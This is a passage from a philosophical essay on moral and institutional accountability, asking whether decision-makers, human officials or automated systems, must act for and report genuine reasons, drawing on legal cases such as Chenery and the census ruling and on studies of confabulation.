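In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna takes the comparison with speech further by dividing the exchange between a wrongdoer and the person who blames her into three stages. The act itself is the "moral contribution", a response such as blame is the "moral address", and the wrongdoer's reply, such as an apology, is the "moral account". In the benefit case, the official contributes by stopping the payment, the family address her with an angry phone call, and she gives an account when she explains herself or says she is sorry.

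The earlier stages, as well as the last, may require a grasp of reasons. McKenna argues that someone with a severe enough moral impairment cannot complete even the first stage, because nothing he does can come from a will with a moral quality that others could blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gary Watson had already made a related point about the second stage. A demand makes sense only if the person receiving it can understand it, so blaming people with little moral understanding loses its point.

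Smith argues that a demand for justification can make sense even when no one is in a position to make it. This is a good answer to the objection that people blame the dead, who can't reply, and blame others in private without saying anything. A historian can ask why a long-dead king broke a treaty, and can hold it against him that he had no good reason, because the king, unlike a plague, was capable of having reasons.

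Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) concerns the authority behind such demands. In his best-known example, someone is standing on your foot. You could try to get him to see that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. This reason would be just as good if it came from a passer-by. Or you could demand that he get off. You would then be claiming the authority to expect it of him, and he would owe it to *you* to move. Darwall thinks that accountability belongs with the second kind of reason. He also thinks that when you make a demand, you presuppose that the other person can accept your authority and move because of it, not merely that he can be pushed away.

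If Darwall is right, the family who ring the benefit office have the authority to ask why, and the official owes them an answer. People can also lack this authority. A colleague who always stops payments without opening the file is in a poor position to criticise the official for not ringing the family, and she might reasonably tell him to look to his own cases. Philosophers call this a lack of standing to blame. She must still answer to the family, because their standing does not depend on his.

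### Answerable without being accountable

Although these theories make answering for something sound very much like being accountable for it, one is possible without the other. This follows from the distinctions that Watson and David Shoemaker have each drawn between kinds of responsibility.

Watson separates attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values. As Levy summarises the idea in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, she is accountable for it if others can fairly sanction her because of it. Susan Wolf's story about JoJo illustrates the difference. JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, grows up to be just like his father, and imprisons and tortures people exactly as he wants to. His actions reveal much about his values, and he could presumably explain them without hesitation. But Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible,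 because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. Watson similarly suggests moderating this kind of blame when someone's circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard for her to develop respect for the relevant standards.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility and takes the psychopath as his hard case. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, each kind responds to a different quality of a person's will: attributability to character, answerability to judgement, and accountability to regard for others. Someone may be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, a psychopath might be able to explain exactly why he cheated a pensioner out of her savings, but be so unable to grasp her claims on him that ordinary blame is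 inappropriate.

Smith thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility, and uses two of Shoemaker's examples to argue for it. In the first, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favourite flowers and she has dropped heavier and heavier hints. She gives up hoping, but she doesn't resent him. In the second, Martha finds out that George has been having several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies by imagining that Martha one day loses patience and bursts out that she doesn't like carnations. Martha now resents George for the flowers too, but nothing about him has changed, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. On Smith's view, George is responsible in the same way for the carnations and the affairs,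 but the affairs are much worse.

This reply is convincing about George, who has the same abilities throughout, but less so about JoJo or the psychopath, who seem to lack an ability that George has. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, thinks that the most basic disagreement in this field is about the role of deserved harm. That would help explain why the argument about George doesn't settle the matter. If blaming someone means that he deserves to suffer for what he did, he must have been able to see that it was wrong, but if blame is a kind of serious criticism, the requirement can be lower.

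Step 1 can be true on either result. It is the claim that being accountable includes being answerable, so it allows someone to be answerable without being accountable. For example, an official who stopped the payment for an excellent reason can still be asked about it, but there is nothing to blame her for. Step 1 would be false if someone could be accountable without being answerable. Shoemaker's theory appears to allow this, because a person might show too little regard for others without having made any judgement about them, as seems to happen in negligence.

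### The other side of the demand

So far the case for step 1 has depended on what the person who acted is like. But Macnamara's *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson as saying that a person is responsible "to others for something". Coeckelbergh (2019) makes these others the centre of his account in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*.

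Coeckelbergh starts from two conditions on responsibility that go back to Aristotle: people must have control over what they do, and they must know what they are doing. Suppose a judge sentences a man partly on the basis of a program's estimate that he is likely to reoffend, and she has no idea how the program reached it. She doesn't fully know what she is doing, because she doesn't understand the program. Coeckelbergh thinks she also fails the man, who can rightly ask her for reasons. He calls people in the man's position "responsibility patients" and argues that they can demand reasons because the decision affects them. If they are unable to, others can do so on their behalf.

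This justifies the demand for reasons regardless of the nature of the decision-maker. The family have a claim to reasons because they may lose their home, and that claim is no weaker if they discover that nobody read their file. Someone who thinks all talk of free will and the quality of wills is confused could still accept this justification.

Being affected by a decision isn't enough to entitle someone to reasons, though. A man whose marriage proposal is refused may be more deeply affected than anyone who loses a month's benefit, but the woman who refuses him need not justify herself. The family have a stronger claim because the office exercises public power over them under rules that are supposed to be the same for everyone. This is close to what Darwall calls authority. But the basis for demanding reasons doesn't settle who can give them. Coeckelbergh openly assumes, without arguing for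 it here, that only humans can really give reasons, so he holds that the people who develop and use a system must answer for it. A reader could agree with him about the family's claim and still think that some machine might one day satisfy it.

### The note in the tray

Suppose the family's neighbour had brought a note from the hospital to the benefit office. The receptionist put it in a tray, meaning to take it down the corridor, and forgot. The family will blame the receptionist when they find out, and they seem right to do so. But he did not forget the note for a reason. If people were accountable only for what they do for a reason, he would not be accountable for forgetting it.

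Smith responds to cases like this by extending responsibility to many unintentional omissions, because what people notice and remember usually reflects what they take to matter, even when they have never thought about it. This account fits George's carnations well, and it would also fit a receptionist who forgets notes from claimants but never one from his manager. But people also forget things that matter enormously to them, as when musicians leave their own violins on trains. Such a lapse does not seem to express a judgement about the importance of violins, and there is no obvious reason why the receptionist's lapse must be different.

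Another common approach is to look for an earlier choice. Perhaps the receptionist decided not to bother with a list, and could have known that notes would get lost. He would then be responsible for the result because he was responsible for the decision that led to it. Sometimes this is what happened. But he may have had a good system that failed one afternoon after working for ten years.

A better reply is that the family can ask him why he didn't pass on the note, and expect either an excuse, such as a fire alarm at the wrong moment, or an admission that he has none. The question makes sense because he could have seen the note as a reason to walk down the corridor, and on most days would have done so. It would make no sense to ask the tray, which can't act for reasons. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for negligence on similar grounds, arguing that it can be fair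 when the person had the capacity to take the precautions he failed to take. So negligence is a counterexample to the idea that people answer only for what they do for a reason, but not to the idea that only creatures capable of acting for reasons have to answer for things.

### Striking a door

The receptionist forgot unintentionally, but people also do some things intentionally and for no reason. Rosalind Hursthouse describes such acts in "Arational Actions" (1991). Someone strikes a door in anger because it has jammed. He isn't trying to open it, and he doesn't believe the blow will hurt or punish it. In Hursthouse's account, people don't act this way to achieve anything, and they wouldn't do it without the emotion. These acts are awkward for Davidson's theory, because no suitable pair of belief and desire seems to explain the blow. One could suggest that the man wanted to relieve his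 feelings, but people don't usually strike doors for that purpose.

A man who strikes his neighbour's door for no particular reason will have to account for the damage, so someone can be accountable for an intentional act that he did not do for a reason. But "No particular reason" still counts as an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?". The neighbour can ask the man why he did it, and it is to his discredit that he has no better answer. He had plenty of reason not to strike the door, and he was able to act on it. He would presumably have stopped if a small child had been leaning against the other side. By contrast, no one asks a patient to justify a knee jerk.

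This reply works only if the man could have stopped. If he was in a state where nothing could have held him back, the right plea is closer to "He wasn't himself", and the demand for reasons begins to weaken along with the blame. This is some further evidence for step 1.

Outbursts of temper can affect decisions. An official who has just had a row with her manager might angrily stop every payment in a pile of files. The row explains why a family in that pile lost its payment, but she may have had no reason for stopping that family's payment in particular. The family would still hold her accountable.

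### The wrong bus

O'Brien's objection goes deeper because it also covers acts that people do for reasons. She accepts that we are answerable for what we do intentionally, but thinks this is fundamentally a matter of holding ourselves to practical standards, as the tea-maker does in boiling the water, rather than of being able to recognise, weigh and act on reasons.

In one of O'Brien's cases, Sorin tells Sada that he is taking the number 78 bus to town. The 78 and the 550 arrive together, and he starts to get on the 550, which isn't going there. Sada asks whether he doesn't need to be on the 78. O'Brien thinks Sada's point is that he has set out to take the 78, that this is the 78, and that he is walking away from it. Most philosophers would take Sada to be asking about his reasons, that is, whether he should be on the 78 given that he has good enough reason to go to town and the 78 is the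 best way to get there. O'Brien thinks this reads too much into the question, because Sada may neither know nor care whether Sorin has good reason to go to town.

In the other main case, Sally is typing late at night when a friend asks what she is doing. Sally says that she must make a syllabus before her class in the morning. O'Brien has two arguments against the usual view that Sally has just given her reason for typing. One is that a reason is a fact, which is abstract, whereas typing and making the syllabus are both things that happen. Sally makes the syllabus by typing, and it is hard to see how one thing that happens could count in favour of another in the way a reason does.

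The other argument follows Sally's point of view through the evening. While she is deciding whether to make a syllabus, she considers that it would help her students. At this point, making it is an option, not a reason for anything. Once she has decided, making it is a commitment, and she looks for a way to carry it out. When she sits down and types, she thinks of herself as making a syllabus. She never treats making the syllabus as a reason to type.

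The first argument looks avoidable, because someone who favours the usual view can say that Sally's reason for typing is the fact *that typing will produce a syllabus*, which is abstract enough. The argument from her point of view is harder to answer, since she doesn't seem to weigh this fact either. But a fact can guide someone who doesn't weigh it, as the direction of the serve guided the tennis player.

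A defender of the usual view might also say that the friend is still only finding out what Sally is doing, and that the demand for reasons comes later. O'Brien replies that criticism can begin straight away. If the friend objects that a syllabus takes days to write, Sally can answer that she has an old one to rework. She then defends herself without saying why a syllabus is worth having.

If the friend asks whether a good night's sleep is more important, Sally might reply that she has no choice because she is the instructor. O'Brien thinks this needn't be a reason to be weighed against sleep. People committed to a role may have to refuse to weigh certain things at all, as a mother would if someone suggested spending the food money on a holiday. But Sally might also say that it would be embarrassing to turn up without a syllabus and that making one will help her prepare. O'Brien concedes that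 answers like this are common and do give reasons. She concludes that reasons sometimes matter to answerability but may not be necessary for it.

This weakens step 1 less than one might expect, because she explicitly says that her subject is a more basic kind of answerability than moral responsibility. The family already know what the official was doing. They want to know why she thought it right to stop the payment instead of waiting or ringing them, which resembles the question about sleep. Some of their questions will be about practical standards, such as whether she checked that the appointment letter went to the right address. A competent official makes that check without treating it as a consideration for or against anything.

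O'Brien's remarks about roles also help in judging the reply "I'm only the review officer, and the rules say stop." Such a reply can be a good one. A cashier who charges the marked price doesn't have to explain why she didn't consider whether a customer deserved a discount. But the benefit rules leave "good cause" undefined, so the review officer's role includes deciding what it covers, and she can't use that role as an excuse for not deciding.

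Finally, someone who could meet only practical standards would be a strange candidate for accountability. If he tied somebody up, he could answer for how well he had tied the knot, but not for tying the person up.

### Paying without answering

In many cases in law and public administration, nobody seems to ask about anyone's motives. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to compensate a person injured by a defective product even if it was as careful as it could be. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when its delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, and the court does not ask what the employer was thinking. One could see these as the most effective form of accountability.

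An employer that must compensate a cyclist for its driver's wrongdoing is, in the terms used here, liable. Legal usage alone can't support this classification, because Juzaszek (2021), in *Philosophical Analysis of Two Types of Legal Responsibility*, notes that the common law's distinction between responsibility and liability is mostly intuitive and not clear enough. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* separates answerability from liability in both morals and law, and adds that anyone who holds a person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer. We can therefore ask whether listening to the employer would have any point, and nothing it could say about its motives would change the sum it owes the cyclist. The court does examine the driver's conduct, because the employer is liable only if the driver did something wrong.

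Institutional accountability is harder to set aside, because its purpose is to make people answer for what they do. The usual starting point is Mark Bovens's "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, or a hospital and an inspectorate. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, but the description does not mention anyone's motives.

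Bovens's account does mention justification, however, so reasons are as central to it as they are to Scanlon's. But it doesn't specify whose reasons they have to be. A ministry can tell an audit committee why its rule about missed appointments is sound, and the committee may accept this, even if the civil servant who drafted the rule twenty years ago chose it mainly to get home sooner. The ministry has then given good normative reasons for the rule without giving anyone's motivating reason. This supports step 1 but raises a difficulty for step 2, which says that the demand is for the reasons on which the decision-maker made the decision.

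### A capacity, and sometimes a reason

The examples of the receptionist, the man at the door and the furious official all suggest that step 1 is too strong. One possible weaker version is that accountability requires a general capacity to act for reasons, but requires an actual reason only when the decision was a considered choice.

The first half of this seems right, and Calhoun (2024) independently supports it in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*. She treats being a responsible person as a status that adults have by default and keep over time, even when they have an excuse for a particular act. People boarding a train, for example, don't first check whether the other passengers are responsible people. She thinks this status requires, among other things, the capacity to meet what others may expect, which includes doing one's job and queuing as well as acting morally. If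 she is right, this capacity belongs to the person rather than to each act, which explains how someone can be accountable for a lapse.

The person must still have this capacity when asked to explain. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out that holding someone answerable requires considering what they are capable of at that point, as well as when they acted. An official who has since developed severe dementia may have been clear-headed when she stopped the payment, but it would be pointless, and rather cruel, to demand that she explain that decision now.

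The official who tossed a coin for each of forty files is a problem for the second half of the candidate. She had a reason for tossing coins, perhaps that it was quick, but none for stopping this family's payment and not their neighbours'. If a decision-maker needed an actual reason to be accountable, she would be accountable for tossing the coins but not for the choice between the two families, and the family will hold that choice against her. The rule applies only to considered choices, but this doesn't solve the problem, because she should have considered the case. If failing to do so excused her, officials could escape accountability by deliberately not considering their decisions.

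So someone can be accountable for a decision they made without a reason, but they need to have had one to give a good answer, at least when the decision called for judgement. The defensible version of step 1 is that someone is accountable for a decision only if they have a general capacity to recognise and act on the kind of reasons that bear on it, and can still be asked for their reasons. When the decision called for judgement, others may demand those reasons, and if there were none, the person has to answer for that too.

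This also changes the rest of the argument. Step 3, that only what acts for reasons has such reasons to give, still holds for any particular decision. But step 4 must now be about what *can* act for reasons, since the coin-tossing official is accountable despite having none. An automated system that stopped payments for no reason would be accountable as she is only if it too had been able to act for reasons. Otherwise it would be like the coin, and the family would have to take their demand to whoever had decided to use it.

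## Whether the reasons offered must be the reasons acted on

Suppose the official stopped the family's housing benefit because she disliked their surname. The family appeal, and the council's lawyer goes through the file looking for a better reason. He finds that they had slightly too much in savings to qualify for the benefit. Nobody at the office had noticed this, but the council now gives it as the reason for stopping the payment.

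According to step 2 of the argument, the family can demand the official's actual reasons for the decision. The lawyer has given them a rationalisation, which is a reason offered afterwards that was not the one acted on. Whether this is good enough depends on why the family want a reason.

A claimant who only wants to know whether they should be getting the benefit loses nothing if the reason offered isn't the one the official acted on. The savings limit settles that, even if the official tossed a coin. "Good cause" is different, because the rules leave it to somebody's judgement. A lawyer can argue that an official *could* have found no good cause for the missed appointment, but that isn't the same as an official having considered the matter and found none.

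If they want to judge the official, the savings are irrelevant. Citing them may do more harm than giving no reason, because it draws attention away from the surname. Her manager should be interested too, since the official also handles other families' files.

The family may also want to contest the decision. If the official had acted on the missed appointment and told them so, they could have answered with a note from the hospital. If the council mentions only savings, they will spend the month collecting bank statements, and if these prove the lawyer wrong, he can look in the file for a third reason. The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1987, after the French authorities refused to recognise the diploma of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football trainer. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) quotes the court's ruling that the authorities must tell people like Heylens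 the reasons for a refusal, so that they can decide whether there is any point in going to court.

### The Chenery rule

American courts have a rule against what the council's lawyer did. The rule is named after the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulated such companies, was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, put the book value of what they would have received under the final plan at about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but it made them give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

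The Court found that the courts had established no such principle for company managers. By then the Commission had a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule because managers control the timing of the whole process. The Court accepted that the Commission might have made a rule on that ground. But it had not, and the Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

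Judges do not hold lower courts or Congress to this standard. They uphold a lower court's judgment if the result is correct, even when the reasoning is wrong, because sending the case back would waste time. The Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated (Stack 2007). In *Chenery*, the Court compared an agency to a jury. If Congress has entrusted a judgment to an agency and the agency hasn't made it, a court that supplied the judgment would be doing the agency's job.

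Black thought the Commission's purpose was already clear and the Court was merely requiring it to use more words. He was right about how the case would end. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and in 1947 the Court, in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, let the ruling stand. Under the rule, then, a party can still lose a second time for a better reason, though in the family's case a new decision might include a phone call. The rule ensures that someone with the authority to weigh the matter has weighed it, and that the losing side knows which reasons to challenge.

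Chief Justice Roberts (2020), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, wrote that when a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, the agency can either say more about the reasons it gave at the time or make a new decision and give new reasons. The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, solely on the ground that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new Secretary defended the decision and added policy reasons, including the importance of sending a message about enforcement. The Court would not consider her added reasons because she had chosen to stand by the old decision rather than make a new one.

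The same choice helps with the ministry's rule about missed appointments, which a civil servant drafted twenty years ago mainly to get home sooner. If the ministry reconsiders the rule and keeps it for the reasons it gives the audit committee, it now acts on those reasons, regardless of the civil servant's motive. If it has only looked for arguments in the rule's favour, it is no better than the council's lawyer.

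However, the Chenery rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, which may not be the reasons it acted on. An official who wrote "missed appointment" in the file while thinking about the surname would have satisfied the rule. Mashaw explains that once administrators have stated their reasons, judges don't inquire into their mental processes without a special showing of corruption or bad faith. If officials stated no reasons at the time, judges may have to inquire. In a case about the route of a motorway, the Supreme Court refused to rely on statements that officials had written for the lawsuit, and allowed the trial court to call the officials to testify.

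### The census question

In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would include a question about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. A group of states, cities and campaigning organisations sued. They expected that many households with non-citizens would not reply, and that some states would lose federal money and political representation as a result.

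The evidence in the Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) included more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. It showed that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross began trying to add a citizenship question to the census about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy didn't know why he wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data, though neither enforces the Act. The part of the Justice Department that does enforce it expressed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Its letter requesting the data drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to meet the Justice Department's need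 for data, the department declined.

The Court held by five votes to four that the evidence supported Ross's decision and that he had reasonably explained why the benefits outweighed the risk of fewer replies. A different majority, sharing only the Chief Justice with the first, then held that his sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to his department. It reasoned that a duty to explain decisions is meant to produce genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine, and that accepting invented ones would defeat that purpose. It did not say that asking about citizenship was unlawful, but the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

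The ruling supports step 2 unusually well, because the Supreme Court had just found that the stated reason was adequate as a justification. But the ruling is narrow. The Court accepted that officials often have political reasons they don't mention, and said that a court may not reject a stated reason just because there may have been others. It objected to Ross's reason because that reason seemed to have played no real part in his decision.

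Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege hidden motives. That risk is real and is a good reason to demand strong evidence before questioning officials' stated reasons, but it doesn't justify accepting a reason that the evidence shows to be a pretence.

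For the family, the ruling might be too lenient. If the official acted on both the missed appointment and the surname, her stated reason is genuine but leaves out what they would most like to know. They would need a law against discrimination as well as a duty to give reasons.

### What the duty does to officials

Ross's director of policy started with a decision and then looked for a reason. A duty to give reasons is supposed to encourage people to start with the reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes how the duty can influence an official before anyone asks her for an explanation. Because she knows she may have to explain her decision, she works more slowly and carefully, and she tends towards decisions she can explain.

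They also quote the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who points out that people who give a reason typically give something broader than the decision itself. If the official writes that the family missed a review and didn't contact the office, her reason applies to everyone who does the same, including people she likes, so she has to consider whether she would accept it in their cases. A dislike of a surname is hard to state as a general reason that she would accept in this way.

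Mashaw thinks that lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic have focused too much on how reasons help courts and litigants. In his view, an authority that coerces people without giving reasons treats them as objects rather than as people who can reason for themselves. He draws on the philosopher John Gardner, who argues that we can't help wanting there to have been adequate reasons for what we did. On this account, someone who tailors her reasons to each audience may be unable to make sense of her own conduct. Mashaw also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's reply to the complaint that explaining every decision would be too much work: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist."

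Mashaw's account of democratic legitimacy seems to require less than step 2. He says people can accept a law they disagree with if reasons *can be given* to show that it is a plausible piece of rational collective action. The savings limit would meet this standard even if nobody at the office had thought of it. His point about respect requires more, because an office that invents a reason for the family is only pretending to reason with them, and Strawson associated that pretence with people we have decided to manage.

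### Stockings, detergent and swapped photographs

So far the main worry has been dishonesty, but honest people may also be wrong about why they acted. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that this is common. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only about 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by features such as the knit or the workmanship. None of them mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

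In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, learning the words raised the frequency of the associated answer (here, Tide) from roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The students tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it, rather than mentioning the word pairs.

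A third experiment, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, is closer to what officials do. Students read a job applicant's file and judged her on several qualities. The researchers varied details in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at an interview. The students reported accurately what had influenced their view of her intelligence, but not what had influenced their other judgements. People who had never seen the file gave much the same answers when they guessed how such details would affect someone. This suggests that the students were also guessing, using common ideas about what influences people.

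In "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task" (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included those who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. People generally explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as the ones they had.

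Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick on answers to a survey about moral questions. Of 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one altered answer as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. So the effect isn't limited to trivial choices.

The stocking study has attracted the most criticism. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. If so, they chose by apparent quality, and position only influenced which pair seemed best. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis makes a philosophical version of this point. He thinks many psychologists confuse the considerations people act on with other things that influence them, and that people are often right about the considerations while knowing little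 about the other influences. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit may therefore be telling the truth. The position of the stockings is an explanatory reason for her choice, but it is compatible with the reason she gave.

This seems right about the stockings, but it can't work for the man who liked earrings, because he can't have chosen the woman for earrings she didn't have. The experimenter had, however, deceived him about which woman he had chosen, and an official with her own file in front of her is rarely misled in this way. Careful questioning can also help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen. People detected 80 per cent of the swaps in those choices.

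These studies show that a sincere and fluent explanation is weaker evidence of a person's reasons than most people assume, though they don't show that people never know their own reasons. They also suggest that the surname might have influenced the official as the position influenced the shoppers, by making this family seem like people who wouldn't bother to turn up. She would then be telling the truth when she said that she had acted on the missed appointment. She would still have treated the family unfairly, but asking for her motivating reasons would not reveal it.

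### Reasons that people cannot report

A defender of step 2 can first distinguish having a reason from reporting it correctly. If the official did act on her dislike of the surname but has sincerely persuaded herself otherwise, the family are still right to hold it against her. It was fair to ask for her reason, even though she answered incorrectly. The same could be true of a machine that acted for reasons and described them badly, but not of a machine that acted for no reasons, because it would have none to misreport.

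This reply is of practical use because her word isn't the only evidence. Nisbett and Wilson could say that the shoppers had overlooked something only because they had another way of finding out what affected the shoppers. Similarly, the Supreme Court didn't need a deposition from Ross to conclude that his reason was contrived. The official's manager could read the notes she made at the time, or check whether she rings people with other surnames when they miss a review. Such patterns are better evidence about her habits than about any particular file, though, and they may not show whether the surname was a consideration she acted on or a bias she didn't notice.

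Step 2 therefore requires the decision-maker to have acted for a reason, at least when others want to judge her or contest her judgement. It allows them to look for that reason outside her testimony, so it doesn't require her to be good at explaining herself.

Evidence of this kind might be easier to collect about a machine. With many programs, an investigator can submit the same file repeatedly and change only the surname, whereas the official is likely to remember the first version. Researchers use similar methods to test the explanations that language models give. A change in the output would show that the surname made a difference. It would not be enough to show that the machine had acted on the surname as a consideration, because the modest test also requires the machine to represent the surname and be guided by it.

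Another reply concerns future decisions. Schauer holds that someone who gives a reason ordinarily commits herself to deciding similar cases the same way. If the official tells the family that a sick child is not good cause, her manager and the next family can hold her to this, even if she made it up on the spot. Some evidence suggests that invented reasons also influence the later opinions of those who give them. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), people accepted altered versions of their answers to political questions, and their opinions were still shifted in the altered direction a week later. The shift was larger among those asked to argue for the altered answers.

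Commitment is valuable, but it can't replace a reason for the decision already made. Even if Ross had sincerely promised to use the citizenship data for the Voting Rights Act from then on, his explanation for adding the question would still have been contrived. An official could invent a respectable rule to cover her dislike of one family, then apply it faithfully to everyone else. Later families would benefit from her consistency, but the first family would still not know why they lost their payment.

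A machine could use this reply only if the reasons it gave affected what it did later. The program that checks the attendance box treats similar cases alike because someone wrote it that way, not because it has given anyone a reason. The language-model agent might tell one family that a child's illness is good cause and then treat the next family's case differently, unless something made it follow its earlier answer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a duty to explain could improve a machine's decisions as it improves an official's, because the duty works by putting pressure on a human decision-maker. The council could promise that its agent would follow its earlier answers, but the next family would then be holding the council to its promise.

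## Why acting for reasons is not enough

Someone can act for a reason, give it honestly when asked, and still be the wrong person to decide whether a family keeps its housing benefit. Four people could get hold of the family's file, and each could act for a reason.

### Four people with the file

The official's six-year-old daughter is visiting the office. She asks what the family did, hears that they didn't come when called, and stamps the file "stop", because at school people who don't come when called miss their turn. If her mother told her that someone had been ill, she might change her mind, since illness is an excuse at school too. But she doesn't know what rent is and wouldn't think to ask.

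Suppose a clever new colleague has no concern for other people. He stops the family's payment because closed files count towards his bonus. He knows they may lose their home, but this matters no more to him than a piece of trivia. If the office paid bonuses for keeping families housed, he would work late to do it, but he would stop if the bonus changed again.

The official who dislikes the family's surname understands rent and eviction, and she rings other families when they miss a review. When her manager shows her the pattern, she gives a separate excuse for each file.

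Finally, a retired headteacher who is waiting for her own appointment finds the file open on an empty desk. She rings the family, hears about the hospital, and stamps the file "continue". This is probably the right decision, and she makes it for a good reason. She would listen if someone showed her a mistake. But nobody has asked her to decide, and she has no right to read the family's papers.

The child and the colleague both lack sensitivity to the moral reasons that bear on the case. The child has some grasp of those reasons but no idea how much weight to give them, and the colleague gives them none. The prejudiced official has the sensitivity but doesn't use it for this family, and she also can't take criticism and change. The headteacher lacks only the authority to decide. The child also fails a further condition, because she isn't a fit object of blame or sanction. Her mother can take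 the stamp away, but it would be absurd to put the child through a disciplinary hearing.

Someone can be accountable only if they are a fit object of blame. Fitness to decide requires authority, but accountability does not, so the headteacher is fully accountable for meddling without it. Sensitivity to moral reasons and openness to criticism matter for both, but accountability requires less of them. An accountable person must be able to see what the family are complaining about and understand a criticism. Fitness to decide also requires weighing the reasons reasonably well and changing when the criticism is right.

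The prejudiced official is therefore both accountable and unfit. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a similar case in which a panel finds Herbert, an executive with the final say on hiring, responsible for rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity. If the panel means that he is accountable, it means that he knew what he was doing, had control over it and deserves blame, and none of these is a reason to leave him in charge of hiring.

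### Receptive, reactive and one's own

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have the best-known theory of how sensitive to reasons someone must be to be responsible. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998, begins with the idea that people have the control over an act that responsibility requires when the act comes from their own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that produces the act, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion.

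Fischer and Ravizza examine the mechanism rather than the whole person because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented. Suppose someone has secretly put a device in the official's brain that will make her stop the payment if she starts to hesitate. She doesn't hesitate, so the device does nothing. She could not have done otherwise, but they would still hold her responsible, because her own thinking produced the decision and, without the device, that thinking could have taken account of a note from the hospital.

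Requiring the mechanism to be strongly responsive, so that the person would see and act on any sufficient reason to act differently, is too strict. An official who knows that she ought to ring the family, but doesn't because it is nearly five on a Friday, would escape responsibility through weakness of will. But it is too weak to require only that she would see a sufficient reason and act on it in some possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who would have refrained in some such situation, which intuitively isn't enough to make the shoplifter responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". An official who would accept a child's illness as good cause only if the child fell ill on a Tuesday would also have a strange pattern.

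Their solution is to require more of a person's ability to see reasons than of her ability to act on them. A mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive* if and only if it is:

- at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, which means that the reasons it would recognise across a range of situations form a pattern that others can understand and that is anchored in reality; and
- at least weakly reactive to reasons, which means that in at least one possible situation it would lead the person to act differently because of a sufficient reason to do so. This reason needn't be a moral one.

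In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responsibility also requires that the mechanism behind an action be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. They come to see, based on the evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices.

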